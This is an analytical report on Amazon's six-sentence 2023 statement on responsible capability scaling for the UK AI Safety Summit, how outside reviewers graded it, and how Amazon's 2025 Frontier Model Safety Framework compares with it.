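# Amazon's 2023 Bletchley statement on responsible capability scaling and what followed

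## What did the UK government ask, and what did Amazon answer?

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. It used the term "responsible capability scaling" for a framework that manages risk as a company builds more capable models and sets conditions in advance for adding safeguards or stopping. Amazon's statement on responsible capability scaling, six sentences in a longer submission, describes how the company judged the risks of its Titan models in October 2023. Titan was Amazon's own family of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. Customers used Titan through Bedrock, a service of the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

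### The request

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, promoted responsible capability scaling in September 2023 at CogX, a technology event in London. TechInformed reported that she invited developers to put forward their plans and said the practice should become as common as a smoke alarm in the kitchen. The companies received the government's questions at about the same time. Google DeepMind (2023) dated the request to September, and Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers the company sent in a letter of 5 October.

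The government published the answers on 27 October. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Some accounts list seven because Inflection joined late, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, noted in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023).

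Responsible capability scaling came first among the nine areas that the UK government listed on the page where it collected the policies. The others were:

- model evaluations and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm)
- reporting and information sharing
- security, including the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
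- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on AI risks
- monitoring for misuse
- controls on training data

On the same day, the government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed 42 practices across nine areas. Outside reviewers soon called these "best practice", as Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues did in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The government itself offered them only as a "potential menu" for the few companies at the frontier, meaning those with models at or near the most capable of their time, and required none of them.

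Seven of the 42 practices concern responsible capability scaling. Under these practices, a company assesses a model's risks before developing or deploying it and continues to monitor them afterwards. It sets "risk thresholds" in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and then assesses the remaining risk. The safeguards depend on the stage of release, since a model used internally raises different problems from one whose weights anybody can download. The company also prepares in advance to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It shares details of its assessments with governments and other AI companies, and makes its board or specific people accountable for the decisions, with some outside verification.

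Most of this depends on the thresholds. The UK government gave the example of a company that aims not to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The company would turn this aim into a threshold, defined by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed it. It would set the threshold low to avoid overshooting it by accident. It would inform the authorities when a model met the threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards were in place.

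The question Amazon received was narrower than this list. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the full submission, reproduces it above the company's reply. The government asked for any policy documents, "draft or enacted", describing the framework Amazon used to manage the development and deployment of increasingly capable frontier systems, including current models. The documents were to give the conditions under which Amazon would consider it unsafe to continue deployment or, as appropriate, development, and those under which it would disclose the risk, for instance to governments. The government expected such a policy to draw on measures Amazon described elsewhere in its submission, such as red teaming and security controls.

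The word "draft" matters because companies had only begun to publish policies of this kind in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. When the answers came out, only Anthropic had published one. But companies could still describe unfinished work. OpenAI (2023) replied that it was developing a Preparedness Framework and planned to track risks including cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. Google DeepMind outlined a process it was exploring, in which staff would assign a model to a risk category before training, check during training that it did not exceed its predicted performance, and let an expert committee decide afterwards whether to relax the safeguards.

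### Amazon's six sentences

Amazon opened by calling the reliable measurement of frontier model capabilities "an evolving science". That was fair, and the government had already called the science of evaluation "nascent" in its own paper and doubted that any fixed set of tests would catch every risk. Given this difficulty, the government recommended cautious thresholds, with expert forecasts and unexpected findings to supplement the tests, but Amazon proposed no thresholds.

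Amazon wrote in its next sentence that AWS "currently uses risk-based approaches" to evaluate Titan. The passage does not cover the other developers' models that Bedrock also offered, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

In the third sentence, Amazon named three methods: use case analysis, threat modelling and red teaming. It did not define them here, but the terms have ordinary meanings. In use case analysis, staff work through what customers will probably do with a model and what could go wrong when they do. In threat modelling, they ask who might want to abuse the system and how. Red teamers then try to abuse it themselves. Amazon used the three together to judge a model's overall risk relative to a baseline. Its example was whether the model makes harm by a malicious actor more likely, or more severe, than "access to the internet alone" would.

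Amazon wrote that, on the basis of its current evaluations, Titan models "do not pose added safety risks" compared to such a baseline. It gave no results to support this, and did not say which harms the testers examined, which Titan models they used, how many people took part or how large an effect they could have detected.

The last two sentences are about future models and about problems that "AWS and the broader scientific community" will need to address, of which Amazon listed three.

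One is a shared way to define and measure a "capability". This matters for thresholds because a rule like "stop if the model can do X" is of little use if two competent testers disagree about whether it can do X.

Amazon and the government also differed on how capability relates to risk. Amazon remarked that "capability does not necessarily correlate with risk", while the government had called capabilities "the key driver of risk". The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a very capable model that only vetted customers can reach, behind filters, may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. That is a reason to consider safeguards and access alongside capability when setting a threshold, as the government's paper already recommended, but it is a weak reason to have no threshold.

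The remaining problem is how to enforce constraints on a model "provably", meaning with something like a guarantee that the model will not use a given ability in a forbidden way. This is a far higher standard than the government set. It had asked for safeguards and an honest assessment of the remaining risk, neither of which requires a proof.

### What the internet baseline can and cannot show

The idea behind Amazon's comparison is usually called uplift: how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources. In rough notation, let *p* be the chance that a malicious actor succeeds and *s* the severity of the harm if so. With the internet alone the risk is *p*₀ × *s*₀, and with the model as well it is *p*₁ × *s*₁. The added risk is the difference,

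*p*₁*s*₁ − *p*₀*s*₀,

and Amazon's finding amounts to the statement that, for Titan, this difference was not above zero.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model helps novices break into an out-of-date web server. They give 50 people a search engine and another 50 the same search engine plus the model (all numbers here are invented). If 10 people succeed in each group, the model has added nothing on this task, even if it produced some alarming text, because people could have found that text with the search engine. If 10 succeed without the model and 25 with it, the model has made a real difference, raising the success rate from 20% to 50%.

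This is sensible to measure because it keeps testers from blaming a model for information that any library or search engine would supply. It can also reveal risk in a model that has no secret information, as OpenAI reported in its own answer to the government. OpenAI's red teamers put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. A test that counted only successes and failures might have missed this difference. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself for someone to obtain such weapons, but that its ability to gather obscure public information and present it in a form non-experts could follow was a key driver of risk.

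A comparison of this sort has several limits. A null result applies only to the tasks and testers involved, and small trials can miss small effects. In the example above, the difference between 10 and 14 successes could easily be chance. A result for the base model may not apply to a modified one, and Bedrock let customers make a private copy of a model and train it further. Amazon's example also concerns a malicious person, so that test would not detect what the government called controllability problems, where a model acts in ways that neither its users nor its developers want.

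The baseline also moves, which is probably the more serious weakness. By October 2023 "the internet" already included other companies' chatbots, and Amazon did not specify whether they counted. If they do, every new release by a competitor raises the baseline. Ten companies could then each correctly find that their own model adds nothing to what is already available, while the help available to an ordinary attacker grows every year. Amazon's 2025 framework defined uplift studies as comparing a model with "other existing resources", including existing tools and technology as well as internet search, so the problem remained.

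Finally, the government had asked for a decision rule, which a measurement of uplift does not provide. Titan's score of zero in 2023 does not show what score would have led Amazon to hold a model back.

### What Amazon left unanswered

In this section, Amazon described how it evaluated its current models but did not address the rest of what the question literally asked. It attached no policy document, not even a draft. It named no condition under which it would stop deploying or developing a model, and it did not say when it would tell a government about a dangerous capability or who in the company would decide.

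Amazon could have argued that the question hardly applied to Titan. The government had said that responsible capability scaling was not designed for less capable systems, and AWS (2023) advertised the Titan Text models for work such as chat, summarisation and copywriting. I think this argument would have partly explained the finding of no added risk, but it would not have covered Titan's successors, and the government had asked about "increasingly capable" systems.

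Amazon doesn't promise a later scaling policy in this section either. The only forward-looking words are about questions that AWS and other scientists "will need to address", and they come with no document, date or commitment to stop.

### How Amazon governed Titan in 2023

Amazon gave much more detail in other parts of the submission, including some that belongs under the heading it left thin. It tested Titan Text's components, its subsystems and the whole system during development, before release and after release. It linked each test to a risk, such as privacy, fairness, safety, controllability or alignment, and recorded who ran the test and whether a person or a machine judged the result. When the development team lacked the knowledge to assess a risk, it brought in experts from outside the team, who could be Amazon's own security specialists or outside red-teaming firms. Amazon also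 listed attempts by "independent parties" to break the model's rules among its options.

Amazon's safeguards began with the training data, which came from licensed, open-source and publicly available sources. AWS reviewed datasets for bias, toxicity, legal problems and quality before use, and took steps to screen out data that could compromise safety. It did not mention looking for material that might give a model dangerous abilities, such as information on making weapons, although the government's paper recommended doing so. After the initial training, Amazon used human feedback to discourage unsafe outputs, then evaluated the model again to decide whether it needed further safeguards. Amazon did not specify what would make them necessary.

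On Bedrock, automated filters checked users' inputs and the model's outputs. They classified each text by type of harm and level of confidence, and could block it. No human read the exchanges and Bedrock did not store them, but AWS used the filters' measurements to spot patterns of misuse. It could suspend a customer who kept breaking the rules.

Amazon gave the most detail on security. It protected Titan's weights with the same defences as its other systems. Staff had only the access their jobs required, engineers could not add code until a colleague had inspected it, and guards and logs controlled entry to the data centres. Before launching any new product, AWS ran a security review and a penetration test (a simulated attack), and it would not launch until staff had dealt with every significant security risk they had found. The submission therefore included something close to a stopping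 rule for security flaws, but it had none for dangerous abilities in the model itself.

Amazon committed to notifying affected customers of confirmed vulnerabilities and said it intended to share intelligence about frontier safety risks with other companies, but it made no comparable commitment to governments.

When Amazon wrote its submission, Titan Text was still in limited preview, open only to selected customers. Amazon planned to use their feedback to inform a public AI Service Card, a document on the model's uses and limits. The limited preview fits the government's advice to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways first, but Amazon did not state what result would have kept Titan Text in preview. AWS made two versions, Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite, generally available on 29 November 2023, about a month after the government published the submission.

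## How did outside reviewers judge the statement?

Two sets of reviewers ranked Amazon's submission fifth of the six, ahead of only Meta's. A group publishing through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, checked how well each submission fitted the government's list of practices, while Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked whether the policies were adequate to the danger of AI smarter than people. A third critic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, looked for rules concrete enough to make a company act and dismissed Amazon's submission as boilerplate.

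### The Leverhulme Centre's review

The Leverhulme review appeared within days, before the summit opened. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, scored each submission against the government's 42 practices. Each practice earned 2 points if the submission met it, 1 if it possibly did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

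| Company | Score | Grade | Where the reviewers said it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security controls; preventing and monitoring misuse |

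The reviewers found Amazon's answers short and less detailed than those of other companies, though they praised its account of physical security at its data centres. They complained that, on reporting, Amazon did not mention risk management or model cards, consider sharing more information with governments, or commit to third-party audits.

The 58% grade covers the whole submission, not just the six sentences on capability scaling. The reviewers put their marks for each practice in a linked spreadsheet, but searches turn up no copy of it, so Amazon's marks for capability scaling are unavailable. They were probably low, because the reviewers took points from Google DeepMind and OpenAI in this area for having no finished policy, even though both had at least outlined one. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy by then, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called publication by the others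 "a particular priority".

Capability scaling made up only a small part of the total score. The government listed seven practices on it, worth 14 of the 84 points, and three on reporting, worth 6. If the marks add up to a whole number, Amazon's 58% means it scored 49 points and lost 35. Losing all 20 points in those two areas would still have left it with 76%, so it must have lost at least 15 points in the other seven areas. Amazon's grade was low because its answers were thin across much of the submission, and it would have been low even with a good scaling policy.

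One weakness of the method is that it gave every practice equal weight. A company could have ignored capability scaling altogether and still scored 70 points, or 83%, slightly more than Anthropic got. Microsoft reached 75% although its answer on scaling only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. The totals are therefore of little use to readers who think that conditions for stopping matter more than, say, research on watermarks.

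The reviewers called their work a rapid review, invited criticism and let readers put their own scores into the spreadsheet. They found that all six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely. No company met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

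The reviewers also scored only what companies had written, so a company got no credit for a precaution it took but did not describe. This must have hurt Amazon, whose answers were short. The approach was reasonable for an exercise meant to increase transparency, but Amazon's 58% is not an estimate of how safely it built its models.

### Did Amazon really leave out model cards?

The complaint about model cards is hard to square with Amazon's text. A model card is a public document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. Amazon did not use the term, but most of its answer on reporting was about its own version, the AI Service Card. Each card had four parts:

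- an overview of how the service works
- its intended uses and limitations
- its design, including fairness, explainability and expected performance, with example results on a test dataset
- advice on deploying it and getting good performance

Amazon was still developing the card for Titan, so the reviewers had no finished card to judge. Amazon's description of its cards also fell short of what the UK government suggested developers publish at the point of deployment, such as evaluation results, the evaluators' expertise and independence, and the model's risks before and after safeguards. The description covered fairness and performance but not dangerous capabilities. One point out of two would have been a fair mark. The statement that Amazon did not mention model cards is true only in that Amazon used a different name for them.

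The complaint about risk management has a similar problem. Amazon began its answer on safety evaluation with the words "Risk management involves" and went on to describe its testing. The reviewers may have meant, though they did not say so, that Amazon did not explain how it would share its risk management processes with others, which the government listed among its reporting practices. That would be a fair criticism.

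The other two complaints are better supported. Amazon made no commitment to give governments more information, although the reviewers found that none of the six companies did particularly well on this. Amazon used outside red teams, and independent assessors validated the general controls protecting its customers' data, but neither is a commitment to let an outside auditor check its models or its decisions about them.

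Correcting the marks would have raised Amazon's grade but not its rank. Two more points would have taken it from 49 to 51, or 61%, which is a D. OpenAI, ranked just above Amazon, had about 62.

### Soares and Gray's rankings

MIRI published its assessment just before the summit began. Soares's standard was far stricter than the Leverhulme group's, because he thought any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk and wanted an indefinite pause. He would have given all six companies an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others". He pointed out that the Leverhulme reviewers had asked only whether the policies satisfied the government, not whether they were good.

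Soares judged that even Anthropic failed, so his verdict on Amazon is less informative than it first appears. But he did think it was a useful first step for companies to start naming the conditions under which they would pause, which Amazon had not done.

Soares and Gray both ranked Amazon fifth, well ahead of Meta and behind Microsoft in fourth place. Soares thought Amazon's policy "far worse" than Microsoft's, while Gray, who had read the documents more closely, thought it only modestly worse. Neither explained this difference, but it probably has more to do with Microsoft than with Amazon. Soares had skimmed the policies and filled some gaps with what he knew of the companies. He thought Microsoft came close to acknowledging the right priorities, perhaps because of its relationship with OpenAI. Gray was less impressed, and objected that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear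 risks or catastrophes.

Amazon's submission does not mention them either. The closest it comes is a rule in its Responsible AI Policy against using its services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation. The two companies therefore did about equally well on Gray's test, which is consistent with the small gap between them in his ranking.

Gray gave Amazon more credit on security. He considered whether outsiders could steal a model separately from whether the company would release something dangerous, and thought different companies were credible on each. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be thinking most seriously about safe deployment, but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. In its answers, Amazon cited measures it had already taken. For example, employees who did not normally work in a data centre had to give a business reason for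 entering, and could access only the parts they needed for a limited time. A team that included former law enforcement staff investigated suspected insiders.

Security matters for capability scaling because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. A company would therefore want security among its safeguards before training a more dangerous model. But security doesn't settle whether the company should train or release that model, which is the decision the government had asked about. Gray also said he did not know the security standards of Amazon's AI teams specifically.

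He cautioned more generally that documents like these contain little to evaluate unless a company argues with the question or gives an obviously bad answer. If one company offers at most $15,000 for a reported vulnerability and another offers $20,000, it is unclear whether the difference matters, and a third company that names no figure might pay more or less than either. Gray thought a meaningful comparison would need the companies' track records and other statements. Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company was creating, so that nobody had to rely on the company's own account.

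The caution applies to the rankings as well, including Gray's own, and with particular force to Amazon's finding about Titan, which came without results.

### Did Amazon need a scaling policy in 2023?

Mowshowitz wrote about the submissions some weeks after the summit and wanted to know which test result would lead to which action. He criticised OpenAI for making no definite commitments, and Anthropic for using words like "unlikely" without attaching a probability. He thought Amazon's answers were generic corporate language of the kind companies publish regardless of how they behave.

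He also offered the charitable reading that Amazon did not yet need a policy with real force because it was not developing frontier models. He was not entirely reassured, because reports about Q, Amazon's new AI assistant, suggested to him that the company's precautions were inadequate even for its existing products.

There are good reasons to read the statement charitably. Amazon offered Titan Text for everyday writing tasks, so detailed safeguards against it helping to build a biological weapon might well have been a waste of effort. Bedrock also carried stronger models from other developers, but the UK government defined a frontier organisation as one that develops frontier AI, which leaves out companies that only distribute it.

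But the government's question also covered Titan's successors. Amazon wrote about "future generations of models" in its reply, rather than saying it was not a frontier developer.

Amazon had also accepted some obligations for those future models in July 2023, when it and several other companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the frontier at the time, and the text listed Titan, GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. Titan's inclusion is weak evidence that it was as capable as the others, since the list included no test results and may have been drawn up to include a model from each of several signatories.

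The White House commitments are better evidence against the charitable reading. For major public releases of more powerful models, the companies promised red teaming with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to publish reports including their safety evaluations. The commitments contained no threshold for stopping, but they were more specific about the dangers of future models than Amazon's answer on capability scaling three months later. Amazon's submission mentioned the commitments only in connection with AI-generated audio and images.

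Reuters published *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* (Hu, 2023) on 8 November, less than two weeks after the government published the submissions. The article reported that Amazon was spending millions on a model it hoped would rival the best from OpenAI and Alphabet. Two people familiar with the project said that Olympus had 2 trillion parameters, which could make it one of the largest models then in training. GPT-4 reportedly had 1 trillion.

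The sources were anonymous, and a large model is not necessarily capable. But if Hu's report was right, Amazon was trying to reach the frontier at about the time it answered the government. Mowshowitz's description would still have fit Amazon's released models, but it would no longer have been much of an excuse. The government recommended assessing risks before development as well as before deployment, because even an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it. A company that waits until it has a frontier model to write its policy has missed the assessment before development.

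Amazon's lack of frontier models is a better reason for a short answer than for the one it gave. Amazon could have written, in two sentences, that Titan was well below the frontier and that, before training a model at or near the frontier, it would publish the conditions under which it would stop. This would have required no new science of measurement.

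## Did Amazon deliver a fuller policy?

Amazon published a fuller policy, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, in February 2025. It names three levels of dangerous ability and bars the company from releasing a model that reaches any of them unless appropriate safeguards are in place. It sets no condition for halting development. Amazon had not promised such a policy at Bletchley, but did in May 2024, when it endorsed a set of commitments at a second summit, in Seoul.

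### The Titan service card

Amazon's promised AI Service Card for Titan appeared about a month after the UK government published the submission. AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation* introduced a card for Titan Text at re:Invent, the company's annual conference. *AWS AI Service Cards* (2023), a user's post on the AWS Community site, was already pointing readers to it on 29 November, the day Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite left preview.

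AWS continued to publish cards for later models. AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier* covers a Titan model from May 2024. That December, AWS (2024) announced cards for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, the first text models in the family that followed Titan.

Amazon therefore kept this promise promptly, but it was a small one. Although AWS listed safety and controllability among the subjects its cards cover, the cards describe models the company has already decided to release and don't set the conditions for withholding one.

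### What Amazon agreed to at Seoul

Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The commitments were voluntary, but much more specific than anything Amazon had offered in 2023. Each company agreed to:

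- assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose them
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- give the public information about how it was carrying this out, and share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate

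If safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company therefore could not meet this commitment by keeping a dangerous model off the market while continuing to train it.

Amazon said it was "proud to endorse" the commitments and described them as in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort (AWSInsider, 2024). The commitments also marked a change in Amazon's position. In October 2023, it had answered a question about stopping conditions with a list of unsolved problems in measuring capabilities. Seven months later, it agreed to set thresholds by a fixed date, whether or not anyone had solved those problems. The Seoul signatories acknowledged that the science was still evolving, and the commitments allowed them to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

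### When the framework appeared

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Amazon's framework is undated, but its file name contains "2-7 final 2-9", which suggests that staff finished it on 9 February. METR (2025) linked to it in the March edition of its overview of such policies. Amazon probably published the framework within a few days of the deadline, though the exact day is uncertain. Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* later connected the framework's publication to the Seoul endorsement, as the framework's opening paragraph does.

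Amazon had already launched the first Nova models in December 2024. This did not break the Seoul commitments, since the deadline was two months away. But these were the "future generations of models" that Amazon had written about in 2023, and customers could use them before the company had said publicly what would stop it from releasing a model. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, applied the framework to a later model.

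### How the framework works

Amazon limits the framework to severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they become larger and more capable. It sets one Critical Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability, in each of three areas:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
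- Offensive cyber operations: the model would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks using them.
- Automated AI research and development: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risks.

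For weapons and cyberattacks, the model must also provide "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. Amazon included automated research because it could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in the other two areas.

These thresholds are high. A model that helped a novice make a biological weapon but not deploy it would not meet them, nor would one that helped an expert design a worse weapon. METR quotes policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that have separate thresholds for help to experts or state programmes. The threshold in the third area is also high because it includes the word "fully", so a model that did nine-tenths of the research and left the rest to people would not meet it.

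Amazon evaluates models during training, before deployment, and before any major update that could meaningfully increase a deployed model's abilities. Before deployment, every frontier model goes through a "maximal capability evaluation", which tests the limits of what it can do in the three areas, and a "safeguards evaluation", which checks whether its protections are adequate.

Testers use several methods because Amazon expects that one will rarely be enough. They run automated benchmarks, some public and some built privately with experts. In-house specialists, outside firms and academics red-team the model. Testers also run uplift studies, which Amazon describes as controlled trials, citing a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Amazon joined.

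If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safety measures to stop users from eliciting the dangerous ability, and security measures to stop anyone from stealing the weights or disabling the protections. Its current safety measures include removing training data that could lead to unsafe behaviour and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Amazon also trains models to resist customers' attempts to undo their safety training through fine-tuning. Its 2023 answer on capability scaling did not address this risk.

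The framework is most detailed on security, which has an appendix filling nearly three of the eight pages. Amazon encrypts model data, requires staff to use hardware security tokens and isolates the computers that train its models. It also uses mathematical proofs to check that critical software, such as its encryption and authorisation systems, behaves as designed. In 2023, Amazon called for ways of "provably" constraining an AI's use of its capabilities. The proofs in the 2025 framework apply to the software protecting the model and do not guarantee that the model will never misuse its capabilities.

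The testers report any result above a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that built the model. Senior leadership reviews the proposed safeguards and how staff will measure them, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It then reviews the evaluation of the safeguards before deciding whether to deploy the model. If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon does not deploy the model until it has found and added better ones.

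Amazon promises to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation" in documents such as service cards when it launches a model. It does not specify how much, so a short statement that the model stayed below every threshold might be enough. It also promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, and sooner if the technology changes significantly.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025?

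The UK government's question and Amazon's original answer are set beside the framework here.

| Subject | UK government's question, 2023 | Amazon's answer, 2023 | Amazon's framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Any draft or enacted policy | None attached | An eight-page policy |
| Models covered | Increasingly capable frontier systems, including current models | Titan | Frontier models developed by Amazon, without a definition of "frontier" |
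| When deployment would be unsafe | Asked for the conditions | None given | A model reaches one of three thresholds without appropriate safeguards |
| When development would be unsafe | Asked for the conditions, "as appropriate" | None given | None given |
| When to disclose a risk, for example to governments | Asked for the conditions | None given | Testers report to senior leadership; Amazon publishes information at launch; no duty to alert governments |
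| Baseline for measuring risk | Not specified | For example, access to the internet alone | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Evaluation methods | Expected references to evaluations and red teaming | Use case analysis, threat modelling, red teaming | Benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies |

The largest change is in the deployment row. In 2023, Amazon said only that it had found no added risk from Titan. In its 2025 framework, Amazon specifies a result that would require it to hold a model back and identifies who would review the decision.

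The moving baseline carried over, since Amazon still sets no date for the tools it compares a model with. As an invented example, suppose novices complete a dangerous task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% of the time with everything public today, and 35% of the time with a new Amazon model. The new model adds 5 percentage points over today's tools, but 25 over those of 2021.

Other companies have avoided this problem. In the policies METR quotes, OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Amazon could have fixed its baseline in the same way and kept the sensible idea of measuring uplift.

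### What is still missing?

The framework's most serious omission is a condition for halting development. When safeguards fail, Amazon must keep looking for better ones before deployment, but it may continue training the model in the meantime. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies lists Amazon among the nine with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. METR had given Amazon feedback on the framework while the company was writing it.

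At Seoul, Amazon committed not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. It is still a signatory, but its framework has no procedure for carrying out that commitment. The gap matters most for automated AI research, because a model able to replace human researchers could be dangerous inside the company that built it, before any customer had access. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous abilities, whether or not the company plans to release them.

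Amazon's wording also leaves some doubt about what counts as deployment. In one passage it says it will not "publicly" deploy a model above a threshold without safeguards, while in others it says only "deploy". It does not explain whether its own staff could use such a model, or whether selected customers could try it in a limited preview like the one it ran for Titan Text.

The framework does not require Amazon to tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon promises to work with governments to understand threats and update the thresholds, and it describes sharing information about security threats with government agencies. Neither would necessarily alert anyone outside the company to a dangerous new model. At Seoul, the companies agreed to share details with their home governments only "as appropriate", so this omission is easier to reconcile with the pledge than the omission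 on development.

The thresholds also have no numbers. If a model raised novices' success at making a weapon from 2% to 10%, one reviewer could call the fivefold increase "material", while another could reply that nine in ten still failed, so they weren't succeeding "reliably". The UK government had wanted thresholds specific enough to prevent such disagreements. Good tests might support a precise number in only some areas, but Amazon could at least have published examples of results that would and wouldn't meet the thresholds.

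Finally, Amazon does not define a frontier model. The Seoul signatories used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read strictly, that definition would exempt a model slightly behind the leaders. In practice, Amazon has applied its safety framework more broadly than that. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes using the thresholds in the safety framework to evaluate the Nova family. But the safety framework lets Amazon decide which of its models to cover, and it does not cover other developers' models on Bedrock.

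### How did outside reviewers judge the framework?

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced grades for the Seoul signatories on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and gave six an F. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received. In its announcement, the Midas Project did not give Amazon's grade or say whether Amazon was one of the ten. It did criticise all the companies' thresholds as vague and incomplete, a description that fits Amazon's.

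SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced a much more detailed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. Amazon got 18% overall, equal to the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

| Dimension | Amazon | Median | Highest company |
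|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 21% | 20% | 49% |

Amazon did worst on identifying risks. Stelling and colleagues objected that Amazon gave no reason for choosing its three areas, or for leaving out others that researchers discuss, such as persuasion and loss of control over an AI. Loss of control was also missing in 2023, when Amazon's example of a risk evaluation concerned only people misusing a model.

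On risk analysis, they criticised Amazon for not stating how much risk it would accept, beyond a general wish to avoid "severe public safety risks". They also thought that having only one threshold per area was a sign of an immature process, since some companies have several. An intermediate threshold could trigger some precautions before a model reached the level Amazon considers critical. They gave Amazon some credit for the phrase "material uplift", because it at least implies that someone should measure the effect.

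Half of the risk treatment score is for putting safeguards in place. Amazon's 38% on this half was the highest of any company, largely because of its detailed security measures. Stelling and colleagues singled out the mathematical proofs, which they thought could help show in advance that security was sufficient. The other half is for monitoring risks and safeguards over time, where Amazon got only 8%. It scored zero on how often it evaluates models, although METR counts it among the companies that address evaluation frequency. Amazon says at which stages it will test a model but doesn't set a regular interval.

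Amazon's governance scores were also mixed. It scored 75% for how it decides whether to launch, and Stelling and colleagues praised its clear reporting line to senior management. It scored zero for internal audit, a dedicated executive risk officer and board oversight. So everyone who decides about a dangerous model is an Amazon executive, and one of them runs the team that built it. Amazon's zero for encouraging staff to speak up seems harsh, because its security appendix describes a "no blame" culture in which employees report problems and escalate doubts.

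Amazon's 18% from SaferAI isn't comparable with the 58% it got from the Leverhulme reviewers in 2023, so the lower score doesn't show that its policy had deteriorated. The Leverhulme group used the UK government's list of practices. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs, and calls the result an aspirational benchmark. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would still get only 54%.

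Like the Leverhulme reviewers, Stelling and colleagues judged only companies' documents, so a company could score well with an excellent policy that it ignored. They also checked mainly whether a commitment existed, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

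## Has Amazon followed its framework since?

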